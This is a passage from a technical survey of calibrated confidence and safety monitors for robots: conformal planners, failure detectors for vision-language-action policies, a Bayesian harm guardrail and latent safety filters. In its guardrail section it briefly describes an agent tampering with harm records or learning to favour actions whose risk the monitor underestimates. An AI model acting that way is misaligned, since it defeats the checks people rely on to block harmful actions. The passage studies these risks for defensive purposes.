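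Suppose the threshold is 0.15, the plastic bowl scores 0.48 and the metal one scores 0.41. Both score above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and that option had scored 0.93, the robot would have acted without asking.

The threshold comes from the scores of the right options in 400 calibration scenarios, where a person has marked the right option in each. For a tolerated failure rate of 15% and a δ of 1%, the binomial calculation sets the threshold at the 44th lowest of these 400 scores. For 99% of calibration sets, the right option then meets the threshold in at least 85% of new scenarios.

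Longer tasks are harder to calibrate because each step changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues handle this by calibrating on whole sequences. They record the score of the right option at every step, given that all earlier steps were right, and use the lowest as the score of the sequence. If the right options score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the sequence scores 0.4. They rank these sequence scores to find the threshold, and the robot applies it at every step. All the right options pass the threshold exactly when the lowest-scoring one does, so the guarantee covers the whole task without dividing the risk among the steps. The calibration stays valid as the robot acts, because until its first mistake the robot follows the same kind of path as those used to set the threshold.

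The table shows two experiments on real robots. The simpler method adds options in order of score until their scores add up to a preset level. Ren and colleagues tuned this level so that both methods planned equally well in simulation.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
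| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced the need for human help by 10% to 24% compared with the baselines. In the sorting task, it still asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

### Where KnowNo's guarantee stops

The method assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the language model picks. In the kitchen tests, the plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because its controller sometimes failed. To complete 85% with that controller, the robot would need the right plan about 97% of the time.

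The guarantee also assumes that the helper always answers correctly. If the helper picks the wrong option in 5% of answers and the robot asks in 67% of tasks, up to 3.4% of tasks fail for that reason alone. New scenarios must also resemble the calibration scenarios, and the text given to the model must describe the scene correctly. If the object detector wrongly reports two plastic bowls, changing the confidence threshold won't correct the error.

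Even when all of this holds, the 85% is an average over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks. If the robot asks a person to choose between two wrong options, the person can stop it. If it has narrowed the choice to a single wrong option, it acts without asking, so nobody stops it.

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) measured how often this happens and proposed a successor to KnowNo that gives the language model better examples to reason from. For each of 400 tasks, a person marks the valid options and the model explains why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar tasks with their explanations, and the model reasons about the new case before it scores the options. The conformal version then uses a threshold to select options, as in KnowNo, while in the direct version the model states which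 options are valid.

They tested the methods with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks that emphasise safety, with a target of 85% for the two conformal methods.

| Method | Right option kept | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong when certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

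KnowNo kept the right option about as often as intended, but it asked needless questions in half of the clear tasks and was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it was certain. The explanations nearly eliminated the needless questions, but the conformal version was still wrong in about a fifth of the cases where it was certain.

The direct version did best on all three measures, though Liang and colleagues describe the choice as a tradeoff because only the conformal version comes with a guarantee. A designer can also certify a fixed method from held-out results. The direct version kept the right option in 193 of 200 cases, so the binomial bound puts its true rate above 92% with 99% confidence, over the 85% target. Conformal prediction adds a threshold that the designer can adjust when a method falls short.

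### How well calibrated the language models are

KnowNo's guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but how often the robot asks for help depends on the quality of the model's scores. Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B. The robot still met its target for correct plans, but the share of tasks in which it needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

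A calibration error doesn't cause this problem if it inflates all the model's scores by the same rule, because the threshold moves with them and the same options pass. A bias toward certain answer letters does more harm, because it raises the score of a wrong option in one question and lowers the score of the right option in another.

Calibration still varies widely between models. In Burleigh's 2026 study of cascades, small models ranged from underconfident to almost certain of every answer. Because these were small models grading students, the results may not carry over to larger models or to instructions given to robots. A designer therefore has to measure calibration on the robot's own tasks.

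### Monitoring policies that output motion

KnowNo needs options expressed in words, whereas a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs the robot's next movements. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *SAFE* that VLAs succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on but only 30% to 60% at new ones. A monitor therefore has to check throughout each run whether the robot may continue.

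The obvious confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its chosen movement. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, have such probabilities because they select movements from a fixed set of action tokens. Gu and colleagues tested how well four measures computed from these token probabilities rank failed runs above successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 for OpenVLA and from 0.47 to 0.69 for a newer model, π0-FAST. Other VLAs generate continuous movements and have no token probabilities.

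Their detector, SAFE, uses the VLA's internal features instead. When the VLA was failing, these features tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. A small network, trained on past runs labelled only as successes or failures, turns the features into a failure score. Averaged over four simulated settings, two versions of SAFE scored 0.81 to 0.82 at ranking runs on familiar tasks and 0.77 to 0.78 on new ones. The best alternative reached 0.74 on new tasks.

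Gu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only successful runs. Conformal prediction gives a limit for each moment of a run, so that a new successful run stays below the limit from start to finish with probability 1 − α. The share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm is then at most α.

This guarantee does not cover failed runs. A detector that ignored the robot and raised an alarm in a random 10% of runs would satisfy it for α = 10% while missing 90% of failures. An alarm also does not mean there is a 90% chance that the robot is failing. If 5% of runs fail and the detector catches 60% of them, it flags 3% of all runs correctly and up to 9.5% wrongly, so as few as 24% of its alarms may be right. The limit on false alarms is not guaranteed on new tasks either, because the calibration runs came from familiar ones.

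### Bounding missed failures too

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set limits on both errors. Their detector also reads internal features, but it trains on each failed run only up to the moment the mistake becomes apparent, because later features would teach it to recognize failures too late to prevent them. A Gemini model marked these moments from video, for about one cent per failed run.

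They choose the threshold with Learn-then-Test. A threshold passes if the tests establish, with 90% confidence, that at most a share α of successful runs raise an alarm and at least a share β of failed runs raise one in time. From these limits and the share π of runs that fail, it follows that the probability that an alarm is right is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With α = 20% and β = 60%, this is 56% if 30% of runs fail, but only 14% if 5% do.

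Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the procedure 14 times on a simulated benchmark, holding out various tasks or whole skills. No threshold passed in 4 to 7 of the repetitions, depending on the target. In the rest, both limits always held on new runs of familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those repetitions and the detection limit in 57% to 90%. A conformal threshold that bounds only false alarms met its limit in 57% to 71% of repetitions on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unseen ones.

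The comparison somewhat favours the tests, because their figures exclude cases where no threshold passed, while the conformal method always gave one. The conformal method's 57% to 71% on familiar tasks is consistent with its guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

The detector is still weak on unseen tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of runs would score 20%. For skills absent from training, their detector scored 39% and SAFE scored 30%. On a real robot with a new task, the scores were 26% and 25%, not far above chance.

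### Other sources of confidence

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the current run will succeed. Its score measures how familiar the situation is from successful demonstrations. Each moment in these demonstrations gets a random row of +1s and −1s as its label, and a small network learns to predict the labels from the VLA's features and the step number. For n similar moments, the best prediction is the average of their random labels, and its mean square is 1/n. A large output therefore indicates a rare situation. A two-parameter curve, fitted to successful and failed runs, converts the score into a probability.

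In simulation with the VLA π0.5, this score achieved 0.88 at ranking failed runs above successful ones, compared with 0.73 for a linear classifier on the same kind of features. Always predicting the average success rate gave a lower calibration error (1.7% compared with 6.2%), but a constant prediction cannot distinguish one run from another. Huang and colleagues also tested the method under changed lighting, layouts and tasks, but they refitted the curve for each changed benchmark, so these tests do not show whether a calibrated probability stays valid when conditions change.

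The results on a real robot are less encouraging. The table gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The last column gives the score for always predicting each task's success rate, which is known only in hindsight.

| Real task | Successful runs | Brier score, VLAConf | Brier score, constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
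| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant guess does at least as well as the network on every task. For the towel, predicting 50% every time would have been better.

The method did better as a trigger for help. In 300 simulated runs, briefly handing control to an expert policy in the riskiest 10% raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, while doing so in a random 9% raised it to 89.7%. But Huang and colleagues identified the riskiest runs after each run had ended, which a robot cannot do while it is working.

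In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) retrains OpenVLA to make its action-token probabilities informative. The training compares a successful and a failed run of the same task at about the same relative time, and penalises the policy unless its confidence is higher in the successful run by a set margin. The ranking score rose from 0.45 to 0.74 on new starting positions of the same ten tasks. A linear classifier on the unchanged policy reached 0.64, and with 100 test cases the difference between 0.64 and 0.74 could be due to chance. The retrained policy completed 55% of tasks, down from 58%. Godwin set no alarm threshold and tested no unseen tasks, so for now the linear classifier, which doesn't change the robot's behaviour, looks like the safer choice.

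Both methods learn from failed runs, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does not need failed runs and instead combines two warning signs. The first is the distance of the VLA's features from those in its training data. The second is disagreement between successive plans, which overlap because the VLA carries out only some of its planned movements before planning again. Disagreement between plans was the better signal on a block task with π0.5, while unfamiliar features were the better signal on a drawer task. The system raises an alarm if either signal crosses its conformal threshold, so a designer has to divide the tolerated false-alarm rate between the two.

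### Testing the threshold on whole runs

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the robot together with the expert that helps it, because an alarm is useful only if the response to it works, and the response changes what the robot encounters next. At each decision, a network predicts how far the movement chosen by the vision-language-action (VLA) model would be from the expert's. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the expert makes that decision.

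The method runs the complete system on the calibration tasks at every candidate threshold and counts failures. A binomial test with a Bonferroni correction determines which thresholds keep the failure rate within the limit, and the system uses the one of these that leads to the fewest requests for help. Because each test covers whole runs at its threshold, the counts include any effects of the robot's own actions and of the expert's mistakes. The method needs a full set of runs for every candidate, and another set whenever the robot's memory of demonstrations changes.

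The experiments covered three VLAs on four groups of simulated tasks, and success rates reached the target in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, the rate was 78.9% against a target of 80%, a shortfall that could be due to chance. With π0-FAST, the average success rate rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% when the expert made 49% of the decisions. It was 65.5% when the same amount of help came at random moments, so the predicted error helped identify when to ask.

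The target success rates were low. On the long tasks, the target for π0-FAST was 40%, and the robot reached 42.7% with the expert, itself a trained policy, making two thirds of the decisions. This kind of guarantee can make failures predictable, but they will still be common if the fallback also fails often.

### Blocking an action that might do harm

All of these thresholds come from runs in which the robot succeeded or failed. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a bound on harm that does not require trying dangerous actions. They propose a guardrail that checks each action before an AI agent takes it and blocks the action if a cautious estimate of its probability of harm exceeds a limit.

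The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which is updated by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Each also assigns a probability of harm to the proposed action. Averaging these probabilities of harm can hide a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts, while using only the theory that predicts the most harm would block almost every action. The guardrail instead goes through the theories from the most to the least probable. It keeps a theory if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps.

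Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the risk of harm under them is 0.1%, 2% and 40% respectively. The average risk, weighted by probability, is 2.6%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail drops the third theory because its 5% probability is less than a tenth of the theories' combined 100%. The guardrail's estimate is then 2%, the highest risk under the remaining theories. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three theories and the estimate is 40%. If the limit is 5%, the guardrail blocks the action only with α = 0.01.

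Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory i), over all theories i that the guardrail keeps.

The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's current probability does not rise on average as data come in. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability always stays at or above δ times its prior. This is above α, so the guardrail keeps the theory.

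This guarantee needs no calibration set or exchangeable data, and it holds even if the agent's actions change what it observes. But the true theory must be among the candidates, and α must suit a prior probability that nobody knows. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound, which uses a single cautious theory, for data drawn independently from one distribution. That bound holds only after enough data, and the theorem does not give the amount.

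The guardrails were tested on a simulated game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent picks one of ten actions and receives a reward, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so with δ = 5% the guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a large α, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the plain average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious estimate in practice.

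Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted a risk of up to 10% per action, because the risk over a whole game could then reach 93%.

Bengio and colleagues name several obstacles to a practical version of the guardrail. The theorems don't limit how many harmless actions it blocks. For realistic theories, it is hard to compute the probabilities and to search for a cautious theory before every action. A complete theory of the world may be too large to handle, in which case the method would need bounds for partial explanations. Someone also has to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability.

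The record of harm may be unreliable too. As long as the recording works, no data can distinguish a theory about actual harm from one about recorded harm. An agent could then make an action look safe by tampering with the record. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the recording first fails. It can therefore still block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm.

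A neural network would probably have to estimate all these probabilities, and the theorems do not cover its errors. An agent that learns which actions pass the guardrail could come to favour those whose risk the network underestimates, in the same way that a planner favours routes whose safety its model overestimates.

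## 2023 to 2026: safety checks on a learned world model

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues weighs many theories of how the world works. A robot that plans from camera images usually has only one, a neural network called a world model. It learns from recordings to predict what the camera will show next. Predicting every pixel takes a lot of computing, so an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the latent. A second network predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action, and a decoder can turn a predicted latent back into an image.

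A world model allows a gate to evaluate an action by its predicted consequences. Bastani's shield did this with an exact simulation, but Park's robot had only a camera and relied on a classifier of the current image. With a world model, such a robot can also simulate an action's consequences, although the simulation may be wrong.

### Predicting safety directly or through a forecast

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, compared two ways of predicting whether a vehicle will be safe a set number of frames from now. A direct predictor maps recent images straight to the answer. A forecast-based predictor uses a world model to predict the future image or latent, which a separate network, the evaluator, then labels safe or unsafe. In simulations of a racing car and a cart that balances a pole, the forecast-based predictors lost accuracy faster than the direct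 ones as the horizon grew. The researchers had expected forecasts to help most over long horizons, because a direct predictor never learns how the vehicle moves.

Mao and colleagues report the opposite in their 2025 extension, which adds newer networks and a donkey car, a small physical car that has to stay in the right-hand lane. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score followed by the miss rate. The F1 score is 100% only if a predictor finds all the safe cases and nothing else. An LSTM is an older type of network for sequences. The last row uses a transformer that forecasts discrete image codes.

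| Predictor | Racing car, 60 frames | Racing car, 180 frames | Cart pole, 30 frames | Donkey car, 90 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, convolutional | 88%, 27% | 74%, 54% | 95%, 34% | 77%, 43% |
| Direct, LSTM | 88%, 27% | 75%, 45% | 86%, 36% | 70%, 39% |
| Forecast, LSTM | 86%, 17% | 74%, 35% | 88%, 39% | 76%, 37% |
| Forecast, transformer with codes | 95%, 18% | 79%, 36% | 88%, 28% | 77%, 42% |

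The advantage in F1 score is clear only for the racing car with the newest forecaster. With LSTMs, forecasting lowered the racing car's F1 score, as it had in 2023. In the last two columns, none of the four forecast-based predictors beat the direct convolutional network. Forecasting usually lowered the racing car's miss rate, which matters more than F1 score for a gate, but at 180 frames every predictor missed at least a third of the unsafe cases.

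### Calibrated chances instead of labels

Because labels are unreliable over long horizons, Mao and colleagues prefer to predict the chance that the vehicle will be safe. They try seven calibration methods, including temperature scaling and histogram binning, and keep the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). For the direct convolutional network, calibration reduced the ECE from 13.9% to 0.9% on the racing car at 180 frames, from 73.9% to 0.6% on the cart pole at 30 frames, and from 28.0% to 7.5% on the donkey car at 90 frames. In both papers, they conclude that calibrated chances are easier to predict than labels.

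That is partly because a predictor that can't tell safe from unsafe can still be well calibrated, like the model that answers 50% for every picture of a cat or dog. The Brier score, which is lower for better predictions, also reflects how well a predictor separates safe cases from unsafe ones. On the donkey car at 90 frames, the direct convolutional network scored 0.216 after calibration, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time, so its predictions would be of little use to a gate. The transformer with codes scored 0.095 on the same task, so the forecast did help there.

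Mao and colleagues also put a bound on the calibration error:

1. Sort a validation set by predicted chance into bins of equal size.
2. From one bin, draw N examples at random, with replacement. Record the gap between their average predicted chance and the share that turned out safe.
3. Repeat this M times and rank the gaps from smallest to largest.
4. Use the gap with rank ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the bound c for that bin.

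If the vehicle's predicted chance is 85% and the bound for that prediction's bin is 9 percentage points, the output is an interval from 76% to 94%. With α = 5%, the bounds contained the gaps found on test data 96.2% of the time for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart pole and 98.5% for the donkey car. The bounds averaged 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points, respectively. Bounds of this size could support a gate that requires 80% confidence but not one that requires 99%.

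The theorem covers only another random draw from the same recorded bin. Suppose a bin holds 100 moments with an average predicted chance of safety of 90%, and 88 of them were safe. With a large N, every draw shows a gap of about 2 points, so the bound is also about 2 points. But the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true rate runs from 80% to 94%. Park's intervals include this uncertainty, which repeated draws from one bin cannot reveal.

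### Distorted and unfamiliar images

Forecasting adds its own distribution shift, because predicted images are blurrier than the real images the evaluator was trained on. Predicted images have no labels, so Mao and colleagues adapt the evaluator without labels. They make several altered copies of each predicted image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and average the evaluator's outputs across the copies. They then adjust the evaluator with one small training step that makes this average less uncertain.

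They tested this on 500 badly distorted, hand-labelled predictions per vehicle. The miss rate fell from 53% to 7% for the racing car, from 22% to 17% for the cart pole and from 18% to 9% for the donkey car. On normal images, the F1 score dropped by at most 2.4 points. The tests checked whether the evaluator's labels were correct but not whether its probabilities were calibrated, and a step that makes the evaluator more decisive could also make it overconfident.

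The adaptation corrects for blur but not for situations missing from the training data. In those, Mao and colleagues rely on the predicted chance to become less certain by itself, which overconfident networks often fail to do. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, instead lower the confidence explicitly when the world model finds the situation unusual. They compute two scores between 0 and 1. The perception score, a, measures how badly the world model's autoencoder rebuilds the recent images, the signal that Richter and Roy used for their novelty gate. The dynamics score, b, measures how unusual the steering commands and the uncertainty of the predicted latents are. Both scores enter the temperature:

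T = T_k · exp(w₁·a + w₂·b),

where T_k is the ordinary temperature for a horizon of k frames and w₁ and w₂ are weights that cannot be negative. If the exponential factor is 2 and T_k is 1, a confidence of 98% becomes 87.5%. A higher temperature moves every confidence towards 50%, so an unusual situation can close a gate that requires more than 50% but never open it.

The researchers fitted the weights on artificial disturbances such as fog and pixelation, then tested a physical donkey car under four other faults: darkness, blur, noisy commands and delayed images. The average ECE was 27.4% without calibration, 21.8% with temperature scaling, 18.4% with the best earlier method and 11.6% with the new one. Leaving out the dynamics score made no significant difference. Noisy steering raises the perception score even though it doesn't change how a single image looks, because it soon takes the car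 to places where the track looks unfamiliar.

An ECE of 11.6% is still large for a gate, and it was no lower on familiar drives (12.1%). In darkness, the underlying predictor also lost most of its ability to rank cases. At 50 frames, it ranked a safe case above an unsafe one only 55% of the time. Lower confidence makes the gate reject more predictions in the dark, but doesn't identify which of the rejected cases are safe. The method has no finite-sample guarantee, and Mao and colleagues name conformal prediction as future work.

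### A danger signal from a vision-language model

An unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous, as with McAllister's black ceilings. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to detect danger directly. They used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a sentence, to compare the camera image with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

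CLIP's judgment is often ambiguous, so they weight it by confidence. A logistic curve turns the difference between the image's matches with two opposing groups of sentences into a probability of danger p, and the weight is

κ = |2p − 1|.

At p = 50% the signal has zero weight, and at 90% it has 0.8 of its full weight. The curve is set from the median and spread of the scores in images from random driving, without danger labels, so it fits the scale of CLIP's scores rather than how often accidents happen. On new racing images, the weight had a ranking score of 0.78 to 0.82 for predicting contact with barriers, where 0.5 is chance.

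The danger signal acts only in training, so the method does not stop the finished policy from acting on a bad decision. During training, the penalty for collisions normally grows after the driving policy has exceeded its collision limit, and the danger signal raises it earlier. On the hardest racing track, adding the weight reduced the average collision cost from 40.2 to 22.5, below the limit of 25, but also halved the reward. In a separate traffic simulator, the share of episodes that exceeded four times the limit was 26% at medium difficulty, compared with 41% under ordinary training. The share rose from 30% to 35% on the easy setting and barely changed on the hard one, where the weight was close to 1 for most images and so suppressed almost nothing.

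### Latent safety filters and imagined escapes

The predictors of Mao and colleagues estimate what happens if the current controller keeps driving. A latent safety filter estimates whether any sequence of actions could still avoid a failure. Its designer trains a classifier ℓ on the latents, with positive values for safe states and negative ones for failures. The value of a latent z is then

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

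where z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. In words, the value is the worst margin along the future if the robot always picks the best action. Suppose a car approaches a wall. If it brakes, the margins are 3, 2 and 1, and the car then stands still. If it drives on, they are 3, 1 and −1. The value is 1, because braking keeps the margin at 1 or above. A negative value means that no action can prevent a failure.

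The filter lets the task policy's action through if the value of the predicted next latent is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value. This is Bastani's shield with a learned simulator and a learned backup policy. The robot learns both the value and the backup policy from the world model's predictions, so this training requires no further real accidents.

Relying on the world model's predictions is also the filter's weak point. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data contained no drives into one of two forbidden zones. When the world model predicted a drive into that zone, the car in the predicted images jumped to a safe place. The filter learned from such predictions to treat the zone as harmless. The maximum in the formula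 makes this error worse, because one wrongly predicted escape is enough to give a positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

### Treating disagreement as danger

In UNISafe, the method that Seo and colleagues propose, the filter avoids transitions that the world model doesn't know. They train several networks to predict the next latent, each as a bell-shaped distribution. Their measure of disagreement, u, is the uncertainty of all the predictions combined minus the average uncertainty of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, u is zero, because the outcome is then noisy rather than unfamiliar. The filter uses the margin

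min{ℓ(z), c·(ε − u)},

where c is a positive constant, so a transition with a disagreement above ε counts as a failure. Since this margin enters the value formula, the backup policy also learns to stay away from places where such transitions would become unavoidable.

Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set ε from familiar runs. For each calibration run, they find the level that all but a small share of its steps stay below, and they choose ε from the ranking of these levels across runs. With a chosen probability, a new familiar run will then have no more than that share of steps above ε. This limits false alarms, as in SAFE, but not the miss rate on unfamiliar transitions. In the car simulation, raising ε by 0.3 above its calibrated value increased the share of unsafe states the filter missed from 5% to 57%.

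In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, noise counted as disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter. Leaving out noise matters because counting it, as in the last row, made the arm stall in more than a quarter of the trials and barely reduced failures further. UNISafe also prevented more collapses than the ordinary filter when a real arm replayed 50 failed attempts at the block game Jenga. But a failure rate of 20% is still high, and Seo and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

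### Adapting to observed errors

Networks that learned from the same data can all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car on a patch of ground where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed low until the car crashed. The 2026 method that adjusts the switching threshold with adaptive conformal inference also failed. It compares the learned value with a target computed from the same learned values, and both had the same error.

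At each step, Cao and Bansal measure an error that the robot can observe, the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these distances into a radius q. The filter searches all latents within q of the next prediction and uses the lowest value it finds. On the fast patch, the errors rose at once, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

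A cap on the radius, computed from calibration runs, keeps the search away from meaningless latents. Because of the cap, the guarantee has several parts. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps in which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_run + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT),

where α is the target, α_run is the share of steps in a calibration run that may exceed the cap, λ is the step size and T is the number of steps. In the robot-arm simulation, α was 20%, α_run 10% and λ 0.05. For a run of 100 steps, the theorem then allows errors beyond the radius in up to 47% of steps. It also says nothing about accidents, and it assumes that runs with the filter resemble the calibration runs, although the filter's interventions change them.

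The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. In the arm simulation, Cao and Bansal's method had the highest success rate when they altered the world model's timing or delayed its images. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. On a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin, they replayed recorded throws in 480 runs. With delayed images, their method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other methods.

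Disagreement between the networks can flag an unfamiliar situation before the robot enters it, but it misses mistakes that all the networks share. Observed prediction error reveals those shared mistakes only after the robot has experienced some of them, which is too late if the first one happens just before a collision.

### When the latent omits the hazard

Neither remedy helps if the encoder has discarded information about an obstacle, because the predicted and observed latents can then match perfectly while the robot drives into it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, showed experimentally that latent safety filters can produce unsafe policies when the latent lacks the features that determine safety.

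In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the effect of such an omission. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's measured position and speed. Each action is a series of five pushes. Before each action, the filter either allows it or brakes the ball. Mootz and colleagues call an action a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either within the five pushes or when the ball brakes after them.

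A classifier gives each action a danger score from the latent and the pushes. The filter refuses an action if its score reaches the threshold τ. To set τ for a tolerated miss rate ξ, Mootz and colleagues take n held-out hazards, rank their scores from lowest to highest, and use the one with rank

k = ⌊ξ(n + 1)⌋.

The held-out set contains one hazard from each of the 598 episodes that had any, since hazards within an episode are related. For ξ = 2%, the rank is ⌊0.02 × 599⌋ = 11. If new hazards are exchangeable with the held-out ones, a new hazard scores below the 11th-lowest held-out score with probability at most 11/599, or 1.8%. If braking always keeps a recoverable state recoverable, a single action makes the state unrecoverable with probability at most 2%.

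As with any conformal threshold, a poor latent leads to more refusals but not more misses. Mootz and colleagues measure this effect by sorting the recorded latents and actions into cells of similar cases and calculating the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions if it accepts none of the recorded hazards. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards. To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, and with it all the safe actions there. Their share of all safe actions is

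Σ aⱼ (over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / Σ aⱼ (over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the minimum. For example, if three cells hold 50, 30 and 20 safe actions and the last two also hold hazards, the overlap is 50%, even if the second cell has only one hazard.

The overlap therefore depends on the size of the cells and the amount of data. It is useful for comparing latents under the same conditions. It isn't a lower limit for the filters in the experiment, which can make different decisions within a cell and may miss 2% of hazards.

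### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three existing safety filter designs. The first trains a classifier on the planner's latent and leaves the world model unchanged. The second also trains the world model on the safety labels, so that the planner and filter share a latent. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone and uses it only for the filter. All three used the same planner and a tolerated miss rate of 2%.

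| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards let through | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards let through | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

A block hazard is a hazard that exists only because of the block. To test whether the filters could detect the block at all, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes. Within each pair, only the block's position differed, making the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent gave both scenes the same decision in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The filter with the separate encoder decided both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs, and the filter on the jointly trained latent did so in 10%.

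The block was visible in the input images, but the planner's encoder learned mainly to make the next latent predictable, which it can do without keeping the block. Adding the safety labels to its training changed little. When a hazard looks just like a safe action, the filter can catch it only by refusing the safe action too. This helps explain why the filters on the first two latents refused about twice as many safe actions.

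With the separate encoder, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as without a filter. Wall collisions fell from 37% of episodes to 6%, and block collisions from 11% to 1%. The filter on the planner's latent reduced wall collisions further, to 1%, but permanently stopped the ball in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal. The results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The guarantee covers the random actions in the recordings, and a planner may propose actions that are hazardous in different ways.

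### Average guarantees and dangerous subgroups

The filter on the planner's latent met its 2% target for the overall miss rate, but it missed almost one in six block hazards. This was possible because block hazards were a small part of the total. For example, if 900 of 1,000 hazards involve walls and 100 involve the block, a filter that misses 3 wall hazards and 15 block hazards has an overall miss rate of 1.8%.

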